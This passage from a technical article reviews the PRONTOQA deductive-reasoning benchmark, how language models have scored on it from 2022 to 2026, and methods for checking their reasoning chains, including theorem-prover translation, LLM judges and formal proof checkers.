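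For the share of correct answers with an invalid chain, *n* is the number of correct answers, not the number of questions. If a model answers 240 of 400 questions correctly and 24 of those answers have invalid chains, the share is 10%, with an interval from 6.8% to 14.4%.

Step accuracy needs more care because the steps are not independent. The 400 five-hop chains contain about 4,400 steps, but a model that takes a wrong turn often makes several bad steps in a row. Statisticians correct for this with a design effect, the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of an estimate. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* applied a design effect of about 5 to a task whose results were correlated within batches. With the same factor, PRONTOQA's 4,400 steps would carry about as much information as 880 independent ones. A simpler method is to resample whole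 chains many times and measure how much the step accuracy varies.

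## What PRONTOQA found and where models stand now

Saparov and He ran their main experiments from September 9 to 11, 2022, on six models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Most of their results concern the most capable of the six, text-davinci-002, which they call InstructGPT. In each experiment, the model answered 400 questions, each preceded by eight solved examples, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

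### The results of 2022

Only InstructGPT did better than chance. Among the smaller models, proof accuracy rose and invalid steps became rarer as size increased from 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 6.7 billion. Text-davinci-001, the version just before InstructGPT, did no better than the original GPT-3. Saparov and He could not explain the jump from text-davinci-001 to InstructGPT, but they suggest it may have helped that InstructGPT could take in about twice as much text.

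InstructGPT handled one and three hops well. At five hops, sentence order mattered a great deal. When the context listed the rules in the reverse order of the proof, accuracy in invented worlds fell to 54.5%, which Saparov and He describe as chance.

InstructGPT also did slightly worse in false worlds than in invented ones and much better in true ones, where its accuracy did not drop between three and five hops. Saparov and He attribute the better results in true worlds to the model using facts from its training to skip hops. For example, a model that has learned that cats are mammals doesn't need to go through "carnivore". Copying from the solved examples may also have helped. Saparov and He saw the reliance on background knowledge as a warning about using such models in unfamiliar situations.

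### Wrong turns

Even in the five-hop questions about invented worlds, most steps were sound. Saparov and He report that 93.2% of steps were strictly valid, 2.4% broadly valid and 5.9% invalid. These shares add up to 101.5%, so either the categories overlap or one of the numbers is wrong. The paper also reports that 93.2% of steps were canonical, but this share should be smaller than the strictly valid share, because a misleading step can be strictly valid but is never canonical. It is safe to conclude only that more than nine steps in ten were valid and roughly one in twenty was not.

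To find out why so many proofs still failed, Saparov and He looked for the first non-canonical step in each one. With InstructGPT, this was far more often a valid but misleading step than any other kind. The model had applied a real rule correctly, but the rule led away from the goal. Invented rules, like the one in the chain about Alex the zumpus, tended to come later.

Saparov and He concluded that InstructGPT was good at making steps but had difficulty with *proof planning*, or choosing among several valid steps the one that leads to the goal. They use "greedy" in their title in its computing sense, where a greedy procedure takes whatever looks best at the moment without considering where it leads.

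Smaller models more often first departed from the proof by making an invalid step or skipping one. These errors were rarer in larger models, whose first departure was usually a valid step that didn't help reach the conclusion. Planning was therefore the main weakness only in a model that could already apply the deduction rule reliably.

Scoring only the final labels could not have revealed this, because a wrong "True" looks the same whether the model made up a rule or applied a valid rule that led away from the proof. Anyone trying to improve the model needs to know which error occurred, because the first calls for better deduction and the second for better search.

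InstructGPT sometimes took misleading steps but then returned to the gold proof and still produced a correct proof. The more steps it spent away from the gold proof, the less likely it was to return.

It is unclear how much planning these questions required. At each concept, the solver either moves up to the next concept or states a property, and no further step follows from a property. In the failures that Saparov and He print, InstructGPT went wrong at the last hop, where it moved up again, as it had on every earlier hop, instead of stating the property it needed. A habit of always moving up would produce the same error, since it gives the right step on every hop except the last. The few printed examples don't show how common this error was, and they don't settle whether InstructGPT failed to look ahead or just continued a pattern.

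### Two attempts at a remedy

Saparov and He tried two other ways of prompting InstructGPT in the hardest setting, five hops in an invented world with the sentences in reverse order. They used 100 questions for each.

The first was *self-consistency*, in which a model answers the same question many times with some randomness, and the answer with the most support is chosen. The PRONTOQA paper sampled 40 chains per question, parsed them into formulas and grouped the chains that gave the same proof. It weighted each chain by the average probability the model had assigned to its tokens, then chose the proof with the highest total weight. This gave 56% correct proofs, compared with 54.5% for the ordinary method.

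The samples for the question about whether Polly is angry help explain why the gain was so small. In one, InstructGPT wrote the correct proof, with an average log probability of −0.047 per token. In another, it went past the concept it needed, made up the rule "Rompuses are not angry" and got the answer wrong, with an average of −0.022. Values closer to zero mean higher probability, so the model gave the wrong chain a higher average probability. The wrong chain is longer, at 17 sentences to 11, but it would have to be more than twice as long as the correct one to have a lower overall probability. Saparov and He concluded that searching harder for the most probable chain would not help with planning.

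The second attempt was to teach the model *depth-first search*, a method that follows one path until it ends, then goes back to the last fork and tries another. The solved examples in the prompt now included wrong turns followed by recoveries, for InstructGPT to imitate. It got 55% of the proofs right. With only 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 64%, so a large improvement is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

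DeepSeek's R1-Zero later developed similar behavior through reinforcement learning, without any such examples.

### Scores on PRONTOQA today

Leading models now get every question right. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, used 500 five-hop questions about invented worlds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 all averaged 100% over three runs, both with solved examples in the prompt and without them. Smaller models were not far behind:

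| Model | Label accuracy on five-hop questions |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 | 100% |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 98.8% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 95.6% |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou accordingly rate PRONTOQA's saturation as "High", which means that it has little room left to distinguish good models from better ones.

These scores are not directly comparable with InstructGPT's 54.5%. They measure correct labels rather than correct proofs, although the two measures were close in 2022. The order of the sentences may also differ. Wang and colleagues print two PRONTOQA questions, and both give the rules in the order of the proof, starting from the most specific concept, which was the easier order for InstructGPT. If the rest of the set does too, the perfect scores were not achieved on the version where InstructGPT fell to chance.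 One of the two questions, which asks whether Alex the zumpus is hot, has the same concepts and properties as in 2022 but with the rules reordered. That question and its answer have been public since 2022.

The test is still hard for some small models. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B got 67.6% of five-hop questions right when it wrote a reasoning chain and 55.2% when it answered directly. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 often failed to produce any reasoning. When Wang and colleagues gave it the question about Alex, it wrote a long stretch of gibberish in several languages.

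### Chains of up to 128 hops

The best models can now handle five-hop problems, so researchers have looked for what still makes them fail. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested three possible sources of difficulty separately: the length of the chain, irrelevant rules, and contradictory premises. The team ran 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on ordinary graphics cards. Nine were reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The other seven were instruction-tuned models, which the team expected to give short, direct answers.

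In the first part, the rules form a single chain, such as "If X0 then X1. If X1 then X2", with random strings in place of X0, X1 and so on. The prompt gives X0 as true, and the model must say whether the last item is "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". The second part keeps the chain at four hops and adds as many as 128 irrelevant rules. In the third part, the chain has five hops, and an extra premise contradicts one of its intermediate conclusions. Islam and colleagues count "Indeterminate" as the correct answer in that case.

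The table gives the range of scores at the longest chain, at the largest number of distractors each model reached, and in the contradiction test. The last column shows the score a program would get by always answering "True".

| Test | Instruction-tuned models | Reasoning models | Always "True" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 128 hops | 100% | 70% to 100% | 100% |
| Four hops with distractors | 80% to 100% | 65% to 100% | 100% |
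| Contradictory premises | 0% to 0.3% | 7.5% to 72.5% | 0% |

Long chains reduced accuracy only slightly for most models, and 14 of the 16 still got at least 95% right at 128 hops. Distractors, which are irrelevant rules, lowered accuracy gradually and by different amounts for different models. Most models still did well with 32 distractors, and nine never fell below 95%, but one version of DeepSeek-R1 dropped to 65% with 64.

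The contradictions caused far more failures. The seven instruction-tuned models answered "Indeterminate" only once in 840 trials. They usually followed the chain to its end and answered "True", as if the contradictory premise were not there. The reasoning models did better, but none was reliable. For some of them, accuracy depended on where the contradiction appeared. One small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right when the contradiction came last and 55% when it came first, while two larger models did better when it came first.

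The good results are hard to interpret because the correct answer in the first two parts is always "True", so a model that always says "True" gets full marks without reasoning. The instruction-tuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has exactly the scores in the last column. The instruction-tuned models also had only 128 tokens of output, too few to write out a proof of 128 hops. But some of them made mistakes when distractors were added, so not all of them were giving a fixed answer. The long-chain result is more convincing for the reasoning models, most of which gave different answers when the premises conflicted.

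The poor results on contradictions are also open to question. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "True" is a defensible answer. The prompt had no instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. Islam and colleagues acknowledge both points and say the test can't show whether a model noticed the contradiction. They also ran only 20 trials for most settings and did not test the leading commercial models.

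Even so, the chain-length result is consistent with Saparov and He's conclusion that models struggle with planning. When the rules form a single chain, the model never has to choose between steps, and distractors unconnected to the chain don't change that. A model could therefore apply modus ponens many times in a row and still be bad at planning.

### Where accuracy still falls

Accuracy drops much sooner on problems with a more complicated structure. Wang and colleagues generated problems with ProverQA's method, in which rules can have several conditions and some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. Accuracy with written-out reasoning fell from 95% on the shortest problems to 59% on the longest, but the decline depended heavily on the correct answer:

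| Steps needed | Correct answer "True" | Correct answer "False" | Correct answer "Uncertain" | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 93% | 93% | 98% | 95% |
| 3–5 | 80% | 87% | 100% | 90% |
| 6–9 | 73% | 59% | 97% | 79% |
| 10–13 | 52% | 49% | 96% | 67% |
| 14–17 | 43% | 29% | 94% | 59% |

A model that can't find a proof may conclude that there is none, which happens to be correct on the "Uncertain" problems. The high scores in that column therefore probably don't mean that those problems stay easy, and the overall score of 59% overstates how often the model could solve the longest problems.

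The same tendency appears in PROLONG, the set of questions about Prolog programs. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* reports that most of the eight models tested scored close to chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20. As the problems got deeper, many models answered more often that the statement could not be proved. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave this answer for 97 of the 100 provable statements. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the 100 unprovable statements, but named the missing fact in only 34 of those cases.

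Depth means something different in PROLONG than in the chains of 128 hops, where results were stable, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. A PROLONG rule usually has more than one condition, and each condition needs its own proof, so the number of facts to check grows much faster than the depth. To separate the effects of depth and length, the researchers asked questions of different depths about the same programs. With the length fixed at about 2,600 tokens, the average accuracy of four open models fell from 86% at depth 0 to 68% at depth 10. Longer programs also lowered accuracy at a given depth.

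In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy stayed fairly stable as problems grew more complex, then dropped sharply, eventually to the level of guessing. Having Qwen2.5-7B write a chain of thought raised its accuracy at nearly every level of complexity, but the sharp drop began at the same level.

On some tasks, more reasoning can help models solve considerably longer problems. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.4 shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the two people at the ends of the line. With lines of 4 to 1,024 people, the model got 77% right when it answered without reasoning and 99.9% at its highest reasoning setting. At 2,048 people, the highest setting scored 94%, but only 65% when some statements were reworded in the form "Bob is behind Amy". The task doesn't require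 a chain of deductions, since the person at the front is never behind anyone and one statement can settle the question. The drop is still informative because the rewording didn't change what the statements meant.

### Planning with more forks

Saparov later helped to test planning on much larger problems. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, measure how difficult a choice is by its *lookahead*, which is roughly how many steps ahead a solver must search to know which step to take next. In one of their examples, Fae is inesam, and the goal is to prove that Fae is detmi. The rules are:

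- inesam → appddi
- inesam → imuack
- appddi → moeodf
- imuack → detmi
- cetgu → imuack

The solver can start by stepping to appddi or imuack, and the words themselves don't show which is better. It has to look one step further to see that appddi leads only to moeodf, while imuack leads to the goal, so the lookahead is 2. A single line of rules has a lookahead of 1, however long it is, because there is only one way to go. PRONTOQA's forks require little more than this, since one branch is always a property with nothing beyond it.

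Existing tests were similarly easy. On the hard part of NLGraph, a set of problems about finding paths through networks, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 96%, but the average lookahead was below 2. Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore generated problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and up to 16 branches at the start. The model must either find a path through a network or, when the same network is written as rules in English, give the next step of a proof.

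The reasoning models did well on simpler problems, but their accuracy dropped abruptly once the problems became complex enough. They also failed on sufficiently long lines with no branches, so choosing between steps can't be the whole difficulty. These lines ran to 1,536 steps, and the models had to write out the whole path, which is much harder than answering "True" at the end of 128 hops. Rameshkumar and colleagues also measured real networks and collections of proofs, and found that most of the problems in them are simple enough for reasoning models, but a minority are far too complex.

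### Which conclusions of 2022 still hold

At least when the rules appear in proof order, it is no longer true that only the largest model can do this kind of reasoning or that performance falls to chance at five hops. A model with 27 billion parameters now gets a nearly perfect score. Qwen2.5-7B does better than chance when it writes a chain of thought, although a model of about the same size could not do so in 2022.

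Background knowledge still influences models' answers in other tests. PRONTOQA can't show this in the best models, because they already get full marks in invented worlds and true worlds can't raise the score. In one ProofWriter question that Wang and colleagues print, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly worked out that Bob is green, but then concluded that he is not white, reasoning that a person in such puzzles typically has one main color. Nothing in the premises ruled out being both.

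The planning result holds in a weaker form. Current models rarely seem to leave a wrong turn uncorrected at PRONTOQA's simple forks, since doing so would usually lead to a wrong label. The reasoning models that Rameshkumar and colleagues tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, still fail on problems that require looking much further ahead. It is less clear whether wrong turns are still the main cause of failure. Wang and colleagues classified 169 of GPT-5's mistakes on their generated problems and found that mistakes on deeper problems came mainly from incorrect inferences or misread premises. This differs from InstructGPT's pattern, but so do the problems and the categories used.

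The original five-hop questions remain useful for comparing small models and measuring how much they gain from writing a chain of reasoning. They could also show whether models with perfect label scores differ in how often they skip steps or take detours, but only if someone checks the chains. According to *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), the released generator can't make harder questions by adding hops beyond four or five, because it builds each world at random from only 17 concept names. The researchers had to generate their own version, with 4,000 questions of up to 64 hops.

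## Checking reasoning written in free text or as formal proofs

PRONTOQA's checker can parse only sentences that fit the grammar of the questions, but current models reason in ordinary prose. When DeepSeek-R1 answered a FOLIO question about a dog called Leo, one of its steps was "Since all pets are animals, Leo being a pet implies Leo is an animal." The step is sound, but it doesn't fit a grammar made for sentences like "Leo is a pet".

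The two main ways around this problem are to have a checker translate the model's sentences into logical formulas or to have the model write its proof in a formal language from the start.

### Translation and a theorem prover

Formalization means translating ordinary sentences into logical formulas that a program can check. Zheng and colleagues combined it with a theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof that a formula follows from given premises. They published their system, MATP (short for "Multi-step Automatic Theorem Proving"), in December 2025. It works in four stages:

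1. The model under test receives some premises and a statement, writes its reasoning, and answers "True" or "False". A program splits the reasoning into sentences and discards tentative ones, such as "Wren is not necessarily a gorpus".
2. GPT-4o translates the premises, the remaining sentences and the statement into first-order logic. It does this in one pass, which makes it more likely to use the same symbol for the same concept throughout.
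3. The theorem prover Vampire tests each sentence against the premises. To find out whether the premises imply a sentence, it adds the sentence's negation to them and searches for a contradiction.
4. MATP looks for a set of correct sentences that together settle the statement.

The third stage labels each sentence True, False or Unknown. Given the facts about Fae the cat, "Fae is a mammal" is True because the premises imply it, and "Fae is herbivorous" is False because they imply its negation. "Fae is asleep" is Unknown because they imply neither.

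The fourth stage is necessary because every sentence in a chain can be true without the chain proving its conclusion. MATP goes through the True sentences in order and drops any that follow from those it has already kept. Vampire then tests whether the kept sentences prove or disprove the statement without the premises. For example, "Fae is a cat. Mammals are warm-blooded" fails this test as a proof that Fae is not herbivorous.

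MATP then sorts the chains into six categories. (The category F1 has nothing to do with the "F1 score", a measure of accuracy that comes up below.)

| Category | Answer | All steps True | Steps prove the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | right | yes | yes |
| T2 | right | no | yes |
| T3 | right | yes | no |
| T4 | right | no | no |
| F1 | wrong | yes | not considered |
| F2 | wrong | no | not considered |

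T3 includes chains that reach the right answer by luck, such as the one that proved something about Anne when the question was about Fiona. It also includes chains that reason soundly but leave key premises unstated. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 produced an example of T4. Working from the fact that Sally is a dumpus, it added "Sally is a gorpus", which the premises don't support, and built the rest of its argument on that.

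In one F1 chain, GPT-4o correctly derived that Bob is white but then gave the wrong answer. In another, LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, kept repeating "Every lorpus is a numpus" until it stalled.

Zheng and colleagues rank the categories from T1 at the top to F2 at the bottom, which puts GPT-4o's correct derivation about Bob below the made-up argument about Sally. This ranking is strange for a system meant to look beyond answers, and the categories are more useful without it.

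### How well MATP labels steps

Zheng and colleagues collected 10,830 reasoning chains that ten models wrote for 1,083 questions. The questions included 384 from PRONTOQA-OOD, 344 from ProofWriter and 355 from FOLIO. The PRONTOQA-OOD questions came from the four-hop subset and are all labeled True.

To test MATP, they labeled the steps of 600 chains by hand. They also used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as judges, prompting each model to label the steps without a theorem prover. The first three rows of the table show how well each method's labels matched the human ones.

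| | PRONTOQA-OOD | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATP, F1 score | 94% | 91% | 84% |
| GPT-4o as judge, F1 score | 48% | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge, F1 score | 61% | 42% | 38% |
| Chains that MATP failed to analyze | 1% | 1% | 32% |

The judges score very poorly here, though the choice of measure exaggerates the gap. The F1 score for a label combines the share of steps deserving the label that received it with the share of steps receiving the label that deserved it. The table reports "macro" F1 scores, which average the scores for the different labels and give each label equal weight, however rare it is.

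Suppose all 200 steps in a sample are True, and a judge marks 199 of them True and one Unknown. The judge gets 99.5% of the steps right, but its macro F1 score is about 50%, the average of 99.7% for True and 0% for Unknown. This probably explains why DeepSeek-R1 as a judge scored 49.8% on QwQ-32B's PRONTOQA-OOD chains and 100% on its own. MATP also has some puzzlingly low scores, such as 52% on DeepSeek-R1's ProofWriter chains. A few mistakes can cause a drop like that when a set has few bad steps.

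A second experiment gives a clearer comparison. Zheng and colleagues took correct chains from PRONTOQA-OOD and damaged some of them in controlled ways, for example by inserting a negated premise or removing key steps, to get 50 chains in each category from T1 to T4. MATP sorted 99% of the 200 chains correctly, DeepSeek-R1 90% and GPT-4o 81%. MATP's lead over the two models was 9 and 18 points, down from more than 40. These chains were also easy to translate, because most of their sentences came from the dataset's own templates.

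MATP classified over 96% of DeepSeek-R1's own chains on PRONTOQA-OOD as T1. This is much better evidence of sound reasoning than the model's label accuracy on the same questions, because a program that always answered "True" would get 100% of the labels right. None of its answers would count as T1, because it would give no steps to prove them.

### What a step has to follow from

Because MATP tests each step against the original premises alone, a true statement passes even if the model reached it by a bad inference.

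Suppose the premises are "Sam is a lorp. Every lorp is a dax. Every dax is blue. Every fim is small." For each step, the table shows MATP's label for the conclusion and whether the stated reasons imply that conclusion.

| Step | Conclusion tested against the premises | Conclusion tested against the stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sam is a lorp and every lorp is a dax, so Sam is a dax. | True | pass |
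| Sam is blue and every dax is blue, so Sam is a dax. | True | fail |
| Sam is a lorp, so Sam is blue. | True | fail |
| Sam is a fim and every fim is small, so Sam is small. | Unknown | pass |

The second step is a fallacy, since things other than daxes might also be blue, but MATP accepts the conclusion because it is true. The third step only leaves out two rules, which most readers would accept. In the fourth step, the inference is valid but the model made up the claim that Sam is a fim, so a check of the stated reasons also has to establish where they came from.

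*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires each step to list its context, which can include only the question's premises and conclusions that have already passed a solver's check. The step must also state any background knowledge it uses, such as "a father is a parent", and then give its conclusion. The solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the context and background knowledge. It does this while the model is still writing, so the system can send a faulty step back for another attempt.

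This design also deals with a weakness of MATP. Many FOLIO chains rely on common knowledge, for example that a low rating is not a high one. If the premises leave this out, MATP labels the step Unknown. *LogicTrack* lets the model state the assumption explicitly, but a language model then has to judge whether the assumption is acceptable, so the verdict no longer rests on logic alone.

A step that does not pass the stricter check is not necessarily invalid. It can also count as unverified because the translation produced a malformed formula or because the solver reached no verdict. On PRONTOQA, Gemini 2.5 answered 99% of the questions correctly, yet 64% of its steps did not pass. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini answered 90% correctly, and only 15% of its steps did not pass. Gemini is unlikely to reason four times as badly on questions this simple, and its steps may just have been harder to translate.

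MATP has a related problem with arguments that begin with a supposition, such as "Suppose Sam is not blue. Then Sam is not a dax, which is impossible." The supposition is legitimate, but when checked as a separate sentence it contradicts the premises, so MATP would label it False. MATP's filter for tentative wording removes some sentences of this kind, including those that contain the word "contradict", but it could just as easily remove a faulty step.

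### Errors in translation

Most of MATP's failures come from the translation. GPT-4o translated "Alex is a gorpus, a sterpus, a numpus, or a gorpus" as if it meant Alex is all of these things. When it translated a sentence about a song "recorded by the South Korean boy band BtoB 4u", it left out the fact that BtoB 4u is a boy band, which the proof needed. In another problem, it used two symbols for "referee observer", so Vampire could not connect the sentences that mentioned it.

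The theorem prover Vampire treats symbols as meaningless, so even a difference in spelling matters. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a translation that uses *like* in one formula and *likes* in another, which a solver treats as two unrelated relations. Other translation errors include a missing parenthesis, a lost "for every" and a premise the translator made up.

People make some of the same mistakes. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists types of translation error, based partly on an earlier study of 604,000 wrong translations by students. The students wrote "and" for "if … then", added or lost a "not", or swapped the two things in a relation, turning "the tiger eats the dog" into "the dog eats the tiger". A translator that handles a whole problem at once can also invent a statement, leave one out, or produce statements that contradict each other.

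A small translation error can change MATP's verdict on a whole chain. In its answer about Leo, DeepSeek-R1 wrote "A pet dog is a type of pet", which is trivially true. GPT-4o translated this as "every dog is a pet", which the premises don't imply. MATP therefore labeled the step Unknown and put a fully sound chain in T2 instead of T1.

On FOLIO, 88% of GPT-4o's translations of single premises were logically equivalent to the reference formulas. But a problem has several premises, and one wrong translation can change the verdict. If errors were independent, GPT-4o would translate every premise of a five-premise problem correctly about 54% of the time. Some errors don't affect the verdict, and Vampire reached the labeled verdict on 71% of the FOLIO problems whose formulas it could process.

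Even this 71% depends on the dataset's labels. When Vampire's result contradicts the label, MATP discards the translation and has GPT-4o try again, up to three attempts in all, and abandons the chain if none works. The 71% must be the rate after these retries, because about 96% of the FOLIO translations could run, and 71% of 96% is 68%, which leaves the 32% that MATP reports as failures.

Using the label in this way is reasonable for a benchmark with known answers, but it has several drawbacks. The method can't work the same way on questions with unknown answers. A bad translation passes if it gives the right verdict. If the dataset's label is wrong, as Zheng and colleagues found for several FOLIO problems, MATP rejects correct translations and accepts only a mistaken one. The remaining chains are also not a random sample, because the sentences hardest to translate have dropped out. MATP's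 results on FOLIO therefore describe the roughly two-thirds of chains it could handle.

Showing GPT-4o its failed translation did not reduce MATP's failures. MATP failed on 118 of GPT-4o's own FOLIO chains with this feedback and 116 without it. For DeepSeek-R1's chains, it failed on 119 with feedback and 111 without.

The errors so far mostly make sound reasoning look faulty, but a translator can also hide a mistake by correcting it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes how ChatGPT-6 translated a faulty proof from ordinary language into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean version was correct, so the check confirmed the theorem but not the original argument, whose mistake was missing from the translation. The better a translator is at mathematics, the more easily it can do this. MATP's translator was an older and weaker model working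 on single sentences, which leave less room for repair, but the same could happen if it tidied up a carelessly worded step.

A formula that runs without errors may also differ greatly in meaning from the sentence it was translated from. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined systems that translate mathematical statements into Lean. Seven of them produced 145 statements that Lean accepted but that failed a check of their meaning. A two-stage review confirmed 132 of these as translation errors. Many were blatant. For example, some statements were true regardless of the facts, and others relied on conditions that nothing can satisfy.

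### Language models as judges

The simplest alternative is to skip the formulas and ask a language model whether each step is correct. This works for any subject and any style of writing. MATP's comparison provides little evidence about current judges because it used GPT-4o, from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025. Tests from 2026 used newer models.

For *LogicGraph*, Wu and colleagues compared the verdicts of several methods with those of human experts. The judges also received a reference solution, but the combination of translator and theorem prover did not.

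| Method | Agreement on steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge | 77% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge, reasoning mode | 87% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as translator, with Prover9 | 98% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as translator, with Prover9 | 99% | 95% |

The table includes DeepSeek-V3.2 as both a judge and a translator. It was wrong on 23% of the steps when it judged them itself, but on only about 1% when it translated them and Prover9 checked the logic. Translation is apparently easier than judging, at least for these problems. Wu and colleagues generated the problems from formulas and showed the translator examples of how those formulas correspond to sentences. The gap would probably be narrower for text that people wrote, such as FOLIO's.

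Judges have to check reasoning without a theorem prover in subjects such as physics and chemistry, where it is hard to write down all the premises. In *PRIME*, Wang and colleagues tested judges on solutions to university-level problems. A judge had to accept a solution only if both its answer and its derivation were right. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was correct on 89% of the solutions, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were close behind in their reasoning modes. Writing out reasoning first raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 77% to 86% and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 77% to 87%.

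These solutions were harder to judge than a typical sample. Wang and colleagues had another model assess each solution eight times and kept only those on which its assessments differed. The judges would presumably do better on ordinary solutions. The judges are also older than the leading models of late 2026.

Judges have particular trouble noticing missing steps. *C2-Faith* (2026) removed steps from the middle of reasoning chains and had GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini score how complete the chains were. All three scored the incomplete chains too high. In the MATP experiments, GPT-4o also made the opposite mistake, rejecting 54 correct steps in the 200 prepared chains.

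Balcan and colleagues treat these two errors separately in their theory of verifiers. They argue that accepting a bad step is often worse than rejecting a good one, because a system that builds on the bad step will spread the error, whereas after a wrong rejection it can have the model try again. That holds for a system that uses a checker to improve its answers, but a benchmark usually allows no second attempt, so both errors distort the score. If a judge rejects 5% of sound steps at random, a model that never makes a mistake will appear to fail on about 43% of its 11-step proofs.

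### Asking for a formal proof

If a model writes its proof in a formal language, nobody has to translate it. This is the approach of PROOFGRID, the 2026 benchmark by Arkoudas and Batzoglou that includes the test in which models had to tell sound proofs from faulty ones. It covers 24 models, and its 15 tasks include writing proofs, checking them and reconstructing missing parts.

Existing proof languages such as Lean are a poor fit for this purpose. Lean is large and has thousands of ready-made lemmas and tactics, commands that can carry out many steps at once. A model that has seen little Lean code will fail however well it reasons. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore use NDL, a language so small that a prompt of a few pages can describe all of it. The core of Fae's proof could look like this, if A stands for "Fae is a cat", B for "Fae is a carnivore" and C for "Fae is herbivorous":

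```
B BY mp on (A ==> B), A;
~C BY mp on (B ==> ~C), B;
```

The sign `==>` means "if … then", `~` means "not", and `mp` is modus ponens. Each line states a conclusion, then the rule and statements used to derive it. NDL cannot express "every cat", so the general rules of PRONTOQA appear here as statements about Fae alone.

The checker keeps a list of the statements a proof may use at each point: the premises, the conclusions so far, and any temporary assumptions. If a step uses a statement that isn't on the list, the proof fails. So unlike MATP, the checker rejects a true conclusion that comes from a bad inference.

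NDL allows a wider range of arguments than PRONTOQA, including reasoning from an assumption, proof by cases, and proof by contradiction. The 400 problems in the basic proof-writing task are still fairly easy. Three-quarters of them involve at most three basic statements, which can be true or false in at most eight combinations. The median length of the shortest correct proof that any model found for each problem was 19 lines.

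### Forgiving small slips

Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer to one of these problems shows why strict checking can mislead. The model explained a correct strategy in clear English, but its formal proof failed almost at once. Gemini had an assumption of the form "p and q and r", which NDL parses as "p and (q and r)". It took the left part to be "p and q" instead of just p.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore built a second checker that tolerates slips of this kind and stops at the first real error. It repairs unbalanced brackets and misplaced semicolons before it reads the proof. It then accepts small mistakes in the use of rules, such as deriving "B and A" instead of "A and B", or naming the rule for the left half of an "and" statement where the rule for the right half is needed. The conclusion still follows in each of these cases. The checker rejects a conclusion that doesn't follow, or a rule applied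 to entirely the wrong kind of statement.

The table shows the share of correct proofs under each checker for some of the 24 models.

| Model | Strict checker | Forgiving checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 92% |
| o3 | 53% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 21% | 60% |
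| o4-mini | 30% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% |

On average, the forgiving checker raised a model's score by 19 points. The gains were smallest for the best models, which made few slips, and for the weakest, which seldom had a workable plan that repairs could save. The models in between gained most, led by DeepSeek-R1 with 39 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed two proofs in five under strict scoring, but most of those failures involved notation.

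Arkoudas and Batzoglou give both sides of whether these slips should count. Even an expert logician would make mistakes in a new language at first, which suggests ignoring the slips. But the language is tiny and resembles many that the models know well, and the prompt explains it with examples. A model that can't follow a few clear rules arguably has a problem with reasoning in a broader sense. The forgiving score is the better measure of whether the steps follow, which is what PRONTOQA tests. The strict score matters more to someone who wants to feed a model's output into other software.

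The errors that remain in stronger models' proofs after the repairs tend to be logical, often because a step uses a statement that the proof never established. Grok-4, for example, tried to apply modus tollens to "if B then A" and "not B", but the rule needs "not A" instead. Weaker models more often produce something that no repair can turn into a proof. Mistral's Magistral made an assumption and, in place of the argument that should follow, wrote only the comment "We will break this down further in the proof."

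The best models score close to the maximum on this task, but PROOFGRID also has much harder ones. On one of its more difficult proof-writing tasks, o3 got 22% of the proofs right and o4-mini got 6%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested models released up to early 2026, and none could solve the hardest tasks.

### Inferences that a model writes and then rejects

A model sometimes makes a faulty inference in a proof but rejects the same inference when asked separately whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that this is common, even among top models that do well on each task. They introduced an "Epistemic Stability Index" to measure how far a model's proofs agree with its separate judgments.

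If a model writes an invalid step in a long proof but rejects the same step in isolation, it can apply the rule in at least one setting, and something about writing a long proof prevents it from doing so there. The model may be writing whatever would lead to a particular conclusion. Wu and colleagues saw signs of this in *LogicGraph*, where models invented intermediate results to connect the premises to the goal.

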